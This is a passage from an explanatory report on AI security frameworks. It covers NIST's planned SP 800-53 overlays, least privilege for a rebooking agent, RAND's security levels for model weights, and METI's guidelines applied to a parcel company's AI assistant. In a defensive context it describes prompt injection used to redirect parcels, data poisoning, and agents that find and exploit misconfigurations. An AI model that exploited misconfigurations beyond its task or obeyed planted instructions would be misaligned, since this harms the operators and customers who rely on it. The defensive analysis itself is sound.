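| Using a single agent | A coding assistant that acts within a company's systems | IR 8605D |
| Using multiple agents | Several agents that share out a complex task | IR 8605D |

NIST chose SP 800-53 because AI systems depend on ordinary IT infrastructure and many organisations already use the catalogue. A bank, for example, can extend its existing controls to a new model instead of building a separate security programme for AI. As with the CSF, NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays.

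The project is well behind its original schedule. NIST aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The main update on the page was the project's new name, COSIS. NIST had planned to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources.

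NIST plans to cover agents last. Starting with predictive AI makes some sense, because researchers have studied attacks on classifiers for longer and NIST can try out its method on a simpler case. But companies that are already giving agents passwords have the least guidance.

### What an overlay entry contains

The annotated outline, which NIST (2026) prepared for its January workshop, shows how the overlays will probably look. NIST starts from its own 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and maps each attack to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have and tailors the selection to the use case. Each entry has the following parts:

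- the control's number and name, and whether it is in the moderate baseline
- the phases in which it applies (model training, deployment, maintenance, or all of them continuously)
- the assumptions behind it, for example that the company already runs a system for managing accounts
- the tailoring, which can be new parameter values, changes to the requirement, extra discussion, related controls or references
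- the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy

The outline has 11 sample entries. Five are for controls in the moderate baseline and six are for enhancements outside it, such as SC-7(10), on preventing attackers from extracting data. NIST lists nearly 50 more candidates, including penetration testing, output filtering and automatic voltage controls.

So far the tailoring consists almost entirely of discussion. None of the 11 entries changes a requirement, and only one, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning, proposes a parameter value. NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk. The first two conditions are useful because they make clear that retraining a model should trigger a scan, but the third still leaves the organisation to choose a value. If the later volumes follow the same pattern,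 they will explain well what each control means for AI but leave organisations to choose most of the parameter values.

NIST also assumes that the AI system has moderate impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. These assumptions keep the overlays short, but they suit a bank better than a ten-person start-up, which may have few of the baseline controls, or a developer of advanced models, whose weights could easily deserve a high impact rating. NIST asked workshop participants for alternatives and may change the assumptions.

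Some entries need care when applied outside their original setting. For SC-7(10), NIST writes that data theft may do less damage during development and training than after deployment, and it applies the enhancement only to deployment and maintenance. That is plausible for a model that predicts when machinery will need repair, one of the outline's two examples. But for a developer whose unreleased model is its most valuable asset, theft during training could be the worst case, so the planned volume for developers should treat SC-7(10) differently.

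### Least privilege for an AI agent

Suppose a travel company has an agent that rebooks customers when airlines cancel their flights. The company wants to achieve PR.AA-05, the CSF outcome on access permissions. NIST maps this outcome to several access controls, including AC-6.

NIST has not published an agent overlay. The nearest substitute is the AC-6 entry in the predictive AI outline, where NIST applies least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents separate identities, and restricting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. It also expects the right permissions to change over a model's life, so a company has to keep them up to date.

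The voluntary practices for agents that NIST and two other US agencies issued on 16 October 2026 add network limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should let an agent contact only addresses on a strict allowlist and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, so that nothing an agent leaves behind carries over to its next task. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies deploying agents can use them too.

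The travel company could put all this together as follows. The settings in the last two rows are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Result for the rebooking agent |
|---|---|
| CSF outcome (PR.AA-05) | The company manages access under a policy and applies least privilege |
| Control (AC-6) | The agent has only the access that rebooking requires |
| Outline for predictive AI | The agent has its own identity and can use only named data and resources |
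| October 2026 practices | The agent can reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway |
| Setting | It can read and change bookings on cancelled flights, but not delete them or see card numbers. It can spend up to €200 per booking. Its access token expires after 20 minutes. The allowlist contains the booking database and two airline systems |
| Test | A tester with the agent's token tries to open a booking on a flight that is still running, to spend €201 and to reach an outside website. The system must refuse and log all three attempts |

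A tester can complete the last row in an afternoon, which nobody could do with PR.AA-05 alone. But the company chose the numbers itself, and a competitor that allowed €2,000 per booking could also claim to follow AC-6.

The example is also easy because the agent has a single, well-defined job. A general office assistant gets tasks that nobody listed in advance, so its operator cannot determine the minimum access it needs until each task arrives. The operator could require an employee to approve access for each task. This limits the damage from a mistake, but employees who see 60 requests a day will probably stop reading them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed stronger governance of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use, so practice here is far from settled.

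Testing an agent's limits is also harder than testing an employee's, because an agent may try many routes to complete its task beyond the three checked in the table. The agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

### Secure development of generative AI

An agent's permissions protect a system in use, but a company that trains models also has to protect their development. NIST covers this in its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices for producing software with fewer vulnerabilities. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts version 1.1 of the SSDF to AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for this publication.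 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still lists the publication as a source for its AI overlays.

Booth and colleagues write for companies that train models, companies that build products on them, and buyers of those products. Most of the tasks are the SSDF's own, with notes on what they mean for AI. The main additions are:

- PO.5.3, to monitor development environments continuously for suspicious activity
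- PS.1.2, to protect the data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning a model from unauthorised access and changes
- PS.1.3, to protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way
- PW.3, to confirm the integrity of the data before using them

All of these apply before a model reaches customers. PW.3 comes closest to a defence against data poisoning because it adds a check between data collection and training. The SSDF did not need this practice when data did not determine how the finished software behaved.

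Each task has a priority of High, Medium or Low. Booth and colleagues also separate recommendations, which an organisation should follow, from considerations, which it should think about. For example, they recommend allowing only indirect access to model weights, so that an engineer could send the model a test question and get an answer but could not copy the weights. Preventing all human access is only a consideration, presumably because engineers sometimes need to inspect a model that has gone wrong. For further protection, they suggest measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and air-gapped environments, which have no connection to other networks.

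They also recommend storing reward models apart from the main model and its data. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, so an intruder who alters it can change what the main model learns without touching the main model. Ordinary software has no close equivalent, and a security team without AI experience could easily overlook it.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the practices can cover, because a model's final weights exist only after training and developers have trouble recording everything that went into them. Developers can use a digital signature to show that nobody has altered the weights since a certain date, but not to show that the training data were clean. They should therefore document which parts of a model their secure practices do not cover, which would be useful to customers.

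The largest gap in SP 800-218A is that it leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it does not cover the machines that hold the weights in memory while they run the model for users. It also describes what to do but not how to do it, although NIST has considered adding implementation examples. The planned developer overlay would help with implementation, because NIST intends to map SP 800-53 controls to the items and practices in SP 800-218A.

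### RAND's five security levels

A developer can follow all of these documents and still not know whether it could stop a particular thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), defines five categories of attacker by their resources and skills. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which is the security needed to stop the corresponding category of attacker.

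| Level | Attacker to resist | What this could look like |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist tries passwords from an old leak |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | A skilled criminal sends staff fake login pages for a few weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled engineer copies files for a criminal group |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A foreign intelligence service treats the developer as one target among many |
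| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | The same service spends years on this one theft |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at companies that develop frontier models, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights. These include unpatched software, stolen passwords, model extraction, bribery, a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, and a military takeover of the building. RAND worked with the experts to score how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it counters. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories but higher for state agencies, so the defences against them appear only at SL4 or SL5.

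The scores are judgments, which RAND describes as a rough centre of expert opinion. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states, so agreement is weakest for the upper levels, where the stakes are highest. They also considered the AI-specific methods very uncertain. RAND thinks the assessments may well underestimate the threat, because most advanced operations never become public.

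RAND looked only at theft, copying and imitation of weights. It excluded data poisoning, and it excluded prompt injection except where the injection makes a system run code. A developer could therefore meet SL5 with a model that someone has already poisoned. The levels are also irrelevant to models whose weights the developer has published, because anyone can download them.

### Management rigour and resistance to an attacker

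RAND drew on the CSF but organised its safeguards into AI-specific categories, which it found clearer than the CSF's, and mapped them to the CSF in an appendix. A more important difference is that a CSF Tier rates how a company manages cybersecurity risk, while a RAND security level describes which attackers could steal one particular asset.

A developer could be at Tier 4 of the CSF but only at SL3. In this hypothetical case, its board reviews cyber risk every month, its suppliers send security data in near-real time, and it learns from every incident. After careful analysis, it decides that it cannot afford to defend against a determined foreign intelligence service, records the decision, and insures itself against some of the loss. This is good risk management under the CSF, but the intelligence service can still steal the weights.

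Conversely, a small laboratory with no written policy would be at Tier 1 or 2, but its cautious founder might keep the only copy of a model on an offline machine in a locked room. The laboratory could then resist many remote attackers who would get into the larger company. However, its security depends on the founder's habits and may disappear when the founder leaves or a customer wants online access. The Tiers are still worth knowing because good management makes security last.

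Evidence from critical infrastructure, for which the CSF was originally developed, gives some reason to doubt that a mature security programme is enough for a company to stop a state attacker. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt such infrastructure, and concludes that the requirements and resources in those sectors do not consistently protect them against foreign states. This evidence does not test the CSF itself, because operators differ in how well they follow it.

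A developer should therefore specify which kind of attacker it is defending against before it sets its Target Profile. "We apply least privilege" could describe SL2 or SL4, so a more useful target is "No single employee can copy the weights, even with help from a foreign government," which the company can design for and hire testers to attack.

### What developers and standards groups did with the levels

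Developers have adopted this idea in their safety policies. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has referred to RAND's levels in its recommendations for securing models with particular dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said the protections were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated state operations directed specifically at the company. Outsiders can learn more from such statements than they would from a Tier, although they are still the companies' own claims.

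Other work has concentrated on SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and support across all four. The aim is to give the US government and industry the option of protecting AI systems from the most capable states if that becomes strategically important, and to stop the great majority of other attackers in any case.

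*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements. The first revision covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing facilities and procuring hardware, because developers would have to start now to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. The definition of SL5 requires only that the security "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers. This caution is appropriate because nobody can run a realistic test against a thousand-person state operation.

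The standard also says that SL5 needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. A detailed mapping is planned from FedRAMP High, the US government's baseline for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and from CNSSI 1253, which covers national security systems. Both select their controls from SP 800-53, so a developer that already uses that catalogue would not have to start again, but it would need much more than the moderate baseline that NIST assumes for its AI overlays.

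RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to the techniques and design knowledge that drive AI progress, setting out five further levels of protection and 44 methods of attack. This knowledge is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an engineer can give some of it away in a short conversation. Access settings like those for the rebooking agent do little to prevent such a disclosure.

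*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a company cannot reach SL5 alone, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, most of the benefit goes to society rather than the company, and only governments have the powers that SL5 requires. It calls for co-funding, procurement guarantees or shared infrastructure. The argument about incentives is convincing, since a company that spends billions on stopping a foreign state earns no extra revenue from it. But public money would not remove the conflict between isolation and sales. SL5 probably requires air-gapped facilities, while customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any hour. Even if a government paid for an isolated building where a developer could train its model, the developer would still have to decide whether to put the same weights on machines that serve the public.

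## METI's guidelines for executives and their use for AI

Executives should decide whether to put valuable model weights on machines that serve the public, because they must weigh sales against security. METI and IPA wrote the Cybersecurity Management Guidelines for executives at companies of every size except the smallest. An executive should at least read the overview, accept the three principles and give the ten directions to the chief information security officer (CISO) or an equivalent. The executive remains responsible for checking the result.

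METI (経済産業省) published the current version of the guidelines, 3.0, in March 2023. It had last revised them in 2017, and since then employees had started working from home, ransomware had begun to halt whole businesses, and attackers had learned to reach companies through their suppliers. In March 2026, 経済産業省's *第12回 産業サイバーセキュリティ研究会 ＷＧ２（地域・中小企業支援） 事務局説明資料* (2026) still presented Ver. 3.0 as the edition in use, and there was no sign of a successor by December. IPA's *中小企業の情報セキュリティ対策ガイドライン* (2026), a similar document for smaller companies, reached version 4.0 in March 2026. It has three principles and seven tasks for executives, so the two documents are easy to mix up.

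The guidelines mention AI only once, in a phrase about "misjudgments in machine learning". An invented parcel company with two AI systems can illustrate how they might apply to AI. The company trained one model itself to flag suspicious parcels. It rents the other, a language model, for an assistant that answers customers and can redirect their parcels. METI gives no advice on either system, so all the company's decisions are applications of the guidelines, not part of them.

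### The three principles

The first principle is that executives should treat cybersecurity as one of the main risks to the business, alongside natural disasters and exchange rates, and lead the response themselves. METI wants them to regard the spending as an investment, although it brings no direct profit. The guidelines include three cost examples from a 2021 report: ¥376 million for a large malware infection, ¥94.9 million for a leak of credit card data from an online shop, and ¥6 million for a minor infection. None of these involves the theft of a model, so an AI developer's executives would need their own estimate, based on what a rival or a criminal could do with a stolen copy.

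The second principle extends this responsibility to the whole supply chain, including foreign offices, contractors and cloud services. METI warns that a company with weak security can become the "perpetrator" of harm to others. According to METI, 975 of the 4,191 small and medium-sized companies that IPA surveyed in fiscal 2024 reported an incident in the year to March 2024, and 685 of those said it had affected their business partners.

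The third principle is to communicate with everyone concerned before an incident as well as during one. METI reasons that people who already talk to each other about risks will report an attack faster and distrust each other less afterwards.

The ten directions put these principles into practice. The last column counts the items for each direction on the guidelines' check sheet.

| Direction | What executives direct the CISO to do | Items |
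|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw up a security policy for the whole organisation | 3 |
| 2 | Set up a system for managing the risk, with clear roles | 3 |
| 3 | Secure money and people | 5 |
| 4 | Identify the risks and plan a response | 3 |
| 5 | Build protection, detection and analysis | 10 |
| 6 | Review and improve the measures continuously | 4 |
| 7 | Prepare a team and procedures for incidents | 5 |
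| 8 | Prepare for recovery and business continuity | 2 |
| 9 | Check and improve security across the supply chain | 3 |
| 10 | Gather, share and disclose information | 2 |

For each direction, METI describes what may go wrong if executives do nothing and gives examples of recommended actions.

### Policy and organisation

Under Direction 1, executives adopt a policy that covers everything the business depends on, make sure employees know it, and publish it. METI argues that executives who do not see cybersecurity as their own risk will fail to decide when an attack calls for closing part of the business. Under Direction 2, executives define who is responsible for what. The CISO should sit on the company's risk committee, and directors and auditors should check that the arrangements work.

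Japan's stock market rules are moving in the same direction. In April 2026, the Financial Services Agency and the Tokyo Stock Exchange proposed a revision of the Corporate Governance Code. CISTEC's *コーポレートガバナンス・コード改訂案の公表について* (2026), a notice from a Japanese export-control centre, reproduces a passage that lists cyber risk and technology leaks among the matters for a company's risk management system to address, with oversight by the board. The theft of an AI developer's model weights would fall into both categories.

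At the parcel company, the executives would first have to decide what the assistant may do on its own. They might let it redirect a parcel to an address the customer has used before, but require an employee's approval for a new one. This is a policy decision because it affects customer service and staffing as well as security, and a CISO who made it alone could expect complaints from the other two departments.

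They would also have to decide who is responsible for each kind of AI problem. A working group of the Japan Network Security Association found that its members could not usefully discuss AI security until they had a common model of it. The group's *CISOがおさえておきたいAIセキュリティの基本* (2026) separates protecting AI, defending with AI, the safety and reliability of AI, and its misuse, including attacks that AI carries out. The first two clearly belong to the CISO. But if the assistant gives customers wrong customs advice, the cause could be a planted web page or an ordinary error, and customer service and the CISO could each leave the case to the other. The executives can prevent this by naming one owner for the assistant's faults, whatever the cause.

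### Resources

In Direction 3, METI sensibly has companies first work out which measures would bring the remaining risk down to a level they can accept, then find the money and staff, and then start work. METI also wants companies to pay security staff properly, plan their careers, and use outside specialists where they cannot hire. It uses the term "Plus-Security" for security knowledge among people whose main job is something else.

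At the parcel company, the customer service manager who writes the assistant's standing instructions is an obvious candidate for such training. The manager may never have thought of this as security work, but a careless instruction to always help the customer could make the assistant easier to deceive.

The executives must also decide whether to hire people to test the assistant by attacking it or to buy this testing as a service. Hiring will be difficult because Japan is short of about 170,000 cybersecurity specialists, according to an estimate cited in METI's March 2026 slides. Even if the company buys the service, METI advises keeping someone in-house who understands the reports. A company that trains large models must also decide how many chips and how much of its engineers' time to set aside for security tests and isolated environments, because its research teams want them too. If the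 executives approve only a cash budget, the CISO may still be unable to run the tests.

### Risk assessment and protection

Direction 4 begins with an inventory of the information, systems and services that the business needs. METI then suggests assessing risks in four steps: identify them, consider the conditions in which they would occur, rank them by frequency and impact, and estimate the financial loss. The company can reduce a risk, avoid it by giving up the activity, or transfer part of it, for example through insurance. It records the risk that remains. METI warns against copying another company's plan and against measures so strict that they disrupt normal work.

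The phrase about machine learning appears in Direction 4, in a list of risks that companies should consider in addition to cyberattacks. The list also includes false information and breaches of foreign law. It is broader than the definition of cybersecurity in the guidelines' own glossary, which covers only preventing leaks and malfunctions that result from cyberattacks. On a plain reading of Direction 4, a company should assess the risk that its model makes bad decisions even if nobody has attacked it. The CSF leaves most of that to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. But METI gives no method for assessing misjudgments and no example of a measure against them, so the phrase does little more than name the risk. The subject has become more important since 2023. In IPA's 2026 ranking of the top ten security threats, cyber risks from the use of AI came third in their first appearance on the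 list.

The parcel company can apply the four steps to the risk that a fraudster uses prompt injection to have parcels redirected. Suppose that the assistant redirects 300 parcels a night, worth ¥8,000 each on average. A fraudster who controlled every redirection for one night could steal up to ¥2.4 million worth of goods, before counting lost customers. The executives can then compare their options:

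- They can reduce the risk by limiting redirections to addresses the customer has already confirmed.
- They can avoid it by taking away the assistant's right to redirect parcels, and pay for more call-centre staff.
- They can transfer some of it to an insurer, after checking that the contract covers fraud through an AI system.
- They can accept it, and record who accepted it and why.

The first option looks best for this company, but the calculation would change if it also delivered jewellery. METI warns that insurance may not cover the whole loss and that insurers may treat an attack by a state as an act of war.

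Under Direction 5, which covers protection, METI recommends several layers of defence, separate network segments, regular checks for vulnerabilities, encryption of important data and ways to detect tampering. It warns that a company that moves to cloud services but keeps its old detection methods will overlook incidents or react late. A company that introduces AI without updating those methods is likely to have the same problem. The parcel company's existing monitoring would show only permitted changes by a valid account, so investigators also need a record of what the assistant read and did. That record contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the executives have to decide how much to keep and for how long.

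Under Direction 6, the company repeats a cycle of planning, acting, checking and improving, and the CISO reports a few indicators to the risk committee. METI suggests five: the likely damage without countermeasures, the length of service interruptions, attendance at security training, the average self-assessed skill of security staff, and the organisation's average self-assessed maturity. All five could look good even while the assistant was following a fraudster's instructions, so the parcel company should also report the share of its own test attacks that succeed. It should repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because an annual review could miss several new versions.

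### Incidents and recovery

For Direction 7, a company sets up an incident response team that can preserve logs, isolate infected machines and report quickly to executives. METI recommends a second team for flaws in the company's own products, and drills that include executives. For Direction 8, the company sets a deadline for restoring each important operation and writes the procedure for doing so. METI notes that restoring the computers may not be enough to restart the business.

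The parcel company's executives should decide before any incident who may switch off the assistant overnight, when no executive is awake. They also need to know how long the company can manage without it. If the company has cut its call centre since introducing the assistant, there may be nobody to take over, and a four-hour recovery target could mean four hours without customer service. Keeping some trained staff on call costs money every month, so the executives should decide whether to do it.

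If somebody has poisoned the training data of the model that flags suspicious parcels, restoring yesterday's backup may bring back the same fault. The company would need an older copy that it trusts, and the executives would have to accept lower accuracy until the staff had trained a new model.

### Suppliers and information sharing

Under Direction 9, a company finds out how secure its partners are and uses contracts to settle who is responsible for what. It can check their security through audits, self-inspections or certificates, and eventually through SCS ratings. If a customer can't negotiate the supplier's terms, METI advises it to buy only after confirming that the remaining risk is acceptable under those terms.

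This is probably the most useful sentence in the guidelines for a company that rents its AI. The parcel company cannot expect a large model developer to rewrite its standard contract, but it can check the terms to see whether the developer stores customers' messages, trains on them, gives notice before changing the model, and reports security incidents. If the terms are unsatisfactory, the executives can choose another supplier or keep delivery addresses out of the prompts. They can also go ahead, but Direction 9 then requires somebody to state that the risk is acceptable.

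METI and the Japan Fair Trade Commission consider it acceptable in itself for a customer to demand security measures from a supplier. However, a dominant buyer can get into legal trouble if it imposes a very low price without accounting for the supplier's extra costs, or makes the supplier buy an expensive service it does not need. METI reports that 96 per cent of the 129 small and medium-sized companies surveyed by the Osaka Chamber of Commerce in July 2025 had been unable to pass on the cost of security measures in their prices. An AI developer that demands tighter security from a small data-labelling firm should therefore expect to discuss the price.

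In Direction 10, METI wants companies to provide information about attacks as well as receive it, through IPA, the response centre JPCERT/CC and industry groups, because those who share useful information get more in return. Since 1 October 2026, a law on active cyber defence has also required designated infrastructure operators to report certain incidents. The Japanese law firm 三宅法律事務所 warns other companies in *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026) not to assume they must register equipment merely because they do business with such an operator.

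Deciding how much detail to share is difficult for the parcel company. The exact wording of a successful prompt injection would help other companies test their assistants, but it could help other attackers copy it until the model's supplier finds a fix. The executives could agree in advance to send the wording immediately to the supplier and JPCERT/CC, and to publish only a general description.

### The check sheet and IPA's visualisation tool

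Companies can assess themselves with a check sheet in the guidelines' appendix. Executives complete the nine items on the three principles themselves. METI expects practitioners to complete the 40 items on the ten directions and executives to confirm the answers. Each item is a statement to tick, such as that the company holds regular emergency exercises. An executive who cannot judge the answers can ask the CISO to explain them, and this explanation may be more useful than the completed check sheet.

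IPA's Cybersecurity Management Visualization Tool builds on the 40 items. A company uses it to rate on a maturity scale how far it has carried out the directions. Unlike a tick box, the scale can show partial progress. METI recommends the check sheet and the tool for the checking stage of Direction 6. The guidelines do not define the levels of the scale, so a company that reports a score should also explain what it means.

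An average score across all 40 items can mislead. Ten items concern Direction 5 (protection) and only two concern Direction 8 (recovery), so protection gets five times the weight of recovery. A company with good firewalls and no recovery plan could still look mature. Companies also score themselves, as they do with the CSF's Tiers.

The check sheet links its items to CSF version 1.1, which had no Govern Function. For instance, the item on a basic security policy has the code ID.GV-1, which no longer exists in CSF 2.0. The first item, that executives recognise cybersecurity as a risk they are responsible for, has no CSF code, though GV.RR-01 in version 2.0, on the responsibility of an organisation's leaders, would now match it. The English edition also contains at least one code that was never in the CSF (RP.PT-1, presumably a misprint for PR.PT-1), and it links the analysis of logs to two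 entries on equipment maintenance. A company can reuse its answers as evidence for a CSF 2.0 Profile, but it should not copy the codes, since some are outdated or wrong.

None of the 40 items mentions AI. The closest one, on preventing "shadow IT" (software that employees use without approval), would cover an employee who pastes customer complaints into a private chatbot account. The parcel company could tick every box and still have no record of what its assistant is allowed to do. A simple remedy would be to complete Directions 4, 5 and 9 separately for each important AI system.

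### How many companies use the guidelines

There appears to be no published survey of how many Japanese companies use the guidelines or the CSF. The nearest figure is the number of downloads, which had reached about 170,000 for Ver. 3.0 when METI reported on it in March 2026. This shows considerable interest, but one company may account for several downloads, and consultants and students download guidelines too.

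Surveys of specific measures give a better idea of practice, at least among smaller companies. The Tokyo Chamber of Commerce published results from 1,218 small and medium-sized companies in January 2025. About 80 per cent said that they took cybersecurity measures, although only 14.7 per cent considered them sufficient. The breakdown of measures was as follows:

| Measure | Share | Related direction |
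|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software | 85.8% | 5 |
| Regular software updates | 68.2% | 5 |
| Staff training | 23.5% | 3 |
| A security policy | 18.4% | 1 |
| Security exercises | 8.6% | 7 |
| A dedicated security department | 2.9% | 2 |

The surveyed companies commonly have the technical basics in place but rarely take measures that need an executive's decision. A small company hardly needs a security department, but a written policy costs little. The survey did not cover large companies, which probably do better, and it had no questions about the guidelines.

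Executives may be more willing than these figures suggest. In a September 2025 survey of 126 smaller companies, 56 per cent rated their management's awareness of security as high or fairly high, and 60 companies wanted to work on an incident response plan. But all 126 had taken part in an IPA security project, so they were probably more interested in security than most.

METI has kept promoting the guidelines. In a 2025 message to executives, *サイバーセキュリティを実践する各企業・団体（経営層）の皆様へ*, it asked them to follow the guidelines and to do more in three areas: buying products that are secure by design, using the support schemes for smaller companies, and explaining security spending to investors as part of the company's long-term value.

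### The alert of May 2026 and Project YATA-Shield

On 7 April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and fix software vulnerabilities. On 18 May, nine Japanese government bodies, including METI, the police and the National Cybersecurity Office (国家サイバー統括室), issued a joint alert to operators of critical infrastructure, local governments and the defence industry. The alert, 国家サイバー統括室's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), warns that attackers could use such models to attack faster and on a larger scale, and could exploit a vulnerability very soon after its discovery.

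The agencies refer executives to METI's Cybersecurity Management Guidelines. They repeat METI's view of security as an investment and ask executives to lead in setting policy, allocating money and staff, checking progress and dealing with problems. The rest of the alert mostly covers carrying out familiar security practices reliably. The agencies cite the UK AI Security Institute, which stressed regular updates, access control, configuration management and logging in its evaluation of Mythos. They also repeat US guidance advising operators to prepare to keep essential services running while cut off from outside networks, and to restore compromised systems while still disconnected.

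The new demand on executives is for speed. The agencies expect that operators will face many vulnerabilities at once, and ask them to re-examine known flaws they have left unpatched. Operators should rank vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood of exploitation and effect on the business, and set up the decision process in advance. For a railway, installing an urgent fix could mean stopping a ticketing system on a weekday. If its executives have not decided beforehand who can order the shutdown, the railway could spend days in meetings while attackers already have a working exploit.

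国家サイバー統括室 and the other agencies also recommend zero trust, active searches for intruders, and the use of capable AI for defence. Nearly all of this advice falls under Thwart and Defend in NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile. The alert contains little about securing an operator's own AI systems beyond a footnote on leaks and the unintended use of data for training. An executive at the parcel company would learn why to patch the servers faster, but not how to restrict the assistant.

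The alert consists of requests and has no deadlines, but the agencies say they will check how far operators have carried out the basic measures. This gives the alert more force than the guidelines have alone.

The government assembled its wider response, Project YATA-Shield, in the same month. According to ITmedia's *AIが脆弱性を探す時代に何が変わる？* (2026), an article on IPA's annual white paper, the package covers infrastructure operators and government bodies, the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, and the use of capable AI for cyber defence. The package includes warnings to infrastructure operators, according to the lawyers 清水 and 石川 (2026) in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*, so the May alert looks like part of it rather than a separate, earlier step.

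On 31 July the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, made YATA-Shield one of two top priorities in its annual plan. It also adopted unified standards for critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, which 清水 and 石川 expected to take effect in October 2026. The standards are mainly for government agencies, but they also set out what ministries and industry bodies should include in their safety rules for operators. Those rules should cover a security policy, treatment of cyber risk as a business risk, money and staff, an incident response team, audits, supply-chain management, and measures against attacks that AI makes faster and larger.

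Executives who have followed METI's ten directions will recognise most of that list. The important change is that ministries are to name the operators concerned, so those companies will find it harder to treat the same advice as optional. AI development is not one of the 16 sectors, so a model developer would come under the standards only through another business, such as telecommunications. The parcel company could be named under logistics.

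## METI's supply-chain framework and Japan's AI-specific guidance

A company that follows all ten of METI's directions for executives may still depend on equipment, software and data that other companies control. METI's 2019 Cyber/Physical Security Framework (CPSF) helps companies work out what they have to trust in their supply chains. METI lists the CPSF as the "underlying framework" of its cybersecurity policies, and industry groups have adapted it to factories, electricity, buildings, space systems and semiconductors.

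### Three layers and six elements

In the CPSF, METI divides connected industry into three layers:

- The first layer contains the connections between organisations. Here a company has to trust that its partners manage their own security properly.
- The second contains the connections between the physical and digital worlds. The company has to trust that sensors turn physical conditions into accurate data, and that machines turn digital commands into the right movements.
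- The third contains the connections within cyberspace, where the company has to trust the data that organisations exchange and process.

Suppose a car-parts factory has a robot that welds brackets. A camera measures the position of each bracket, and an AI model decides where to weld. A specialist supplier trained the model and sends a monthly update trained on images from several customers' factories.

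In the first layer, the factory has to trust the model's supplier. An intruder in the supplier's network could put an altered model into the monthly update, and the factory's firewall would let it through as a normal delivery. The factory can ask the supplier for evidence of its security and write security requirements into the contract.

In the second layer, the camera's reading has to be trustworthy. If someone changes the calibration so that every bracket appears five millimetres too far to the left, the model will weld them all in the wrong place. Encryption would not help, because the reading is already false when it leaves the camera. A daily test with a reference part would reveal the error.

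The training data belong to the third layer. Another customer's images could be mislabelled or poisoned, and the factory has no contract with that customer. The factory could keep its own test images and install an update only if the new model passes.

METI also names six elements that make up a supply chain, so that a company can look for weaknesses in each.

| Element | Examples for the welding robot |
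|---|---|
| Organisations | The factory, the model's supplier and the other customers who send images |
| People | The robot's operators and the supplier's engineers who can release an update |
| Components | The arm, the camera, the controller and its software |
| Data | Camera images, position readings and the training set |
| Procedures | The steps by which the factory approves a new version of the model |
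| Systems | The welding station as a whole and the supplier's training platform |

A trained model does not fit neatly into this list because it is software whose behaviour comes from data. An engineer would probably enter it as a component and check its version and digital signature, but the signature does not verify the training data. The factory should therefore list the model as a component and its training set as data, and link the two entries.

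The three layers also don't cover whether an AI model draws the right conclusion from its input, only whether it receives the right input from trustworthy partners. For example, someone could stick reflective tape on a bracket in a pattern that makes the model misjudge the bracket's position. The robot would then weld in the wrong place, even though the supplier is honest, the camera has accurately recorded what was in front of it, and nobody has altered any data. The factory would have to test the model's conclusions separately.

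METI mapped the measures in the 2019 edition of the CPSF to CSF version 1.1 and did not move to version 2.0 until the draft revision of October 2026. Its October 2025 guidelines for semiconductor factories had already combined the CPSF with CSF 2.0. METI is also turning the three-layer model into an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5689, which it hoped would be published around the summer of 2026.

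### SCS evaluation

It is hard for the welding factory to judge its supplier's security from outside, and the supplier may get a different list of dozens or hundreds of questions from each customer. METI designed the supply chain security (SCS) evaluation scheme to replace those lists with a common set of requirements. A buyer tells a supplier which star level it expects, and the supplier can show the same result to all its customers. The scheme is voluntary, and METI does not regard it as a ranking of companies.

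| Level | Attacks it is meant for | What the company does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
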